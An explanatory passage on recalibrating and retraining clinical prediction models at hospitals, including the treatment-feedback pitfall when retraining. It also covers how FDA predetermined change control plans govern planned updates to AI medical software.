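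With 25 cases, such a hospital can notice that a model predicts twice as much sepsis as occurs and adjust the intercept, but it can't retrain a network with confidence. Developers could reasonably train and test models on data from many hospitals, leaving each hospital to adjust only as many parameters as its data can support.

Repeated updating can cause harm when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for a group of patients, which triggers an alarm, and the resulting treatment halves that risk. A model retrained on the new outcomes will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. If 15% is below the alarm threshold, they may not receive the treatment that lowered the risk. The hospital therefore needs to record who was treated because of an alarm and account for this before it retrains the model.

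### US rules on planned updates

Regulation could also make frequent recalibration or retraining impractical in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices, and a manufacturer may have to submit a new marketing application when it changes that software.

The FDA can authorise future changes in advance if the manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan in its original application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA published guidance on these plans for AI software on 4 December 2024. It issued a later version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), and lists that version as final in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

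Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that manufacturers can use a plan for future changes in all three main routes to market: premarket approval, 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification. Manufacturers don't need a new application for each change the plan covers, but they still have duties on labelling and quality control, and some modifications require a new submission. A manufacturer that expects to recalibrate its model at each hospital, or to retrain it every year, therefore has good reason to specify this in the plan before the first sale.
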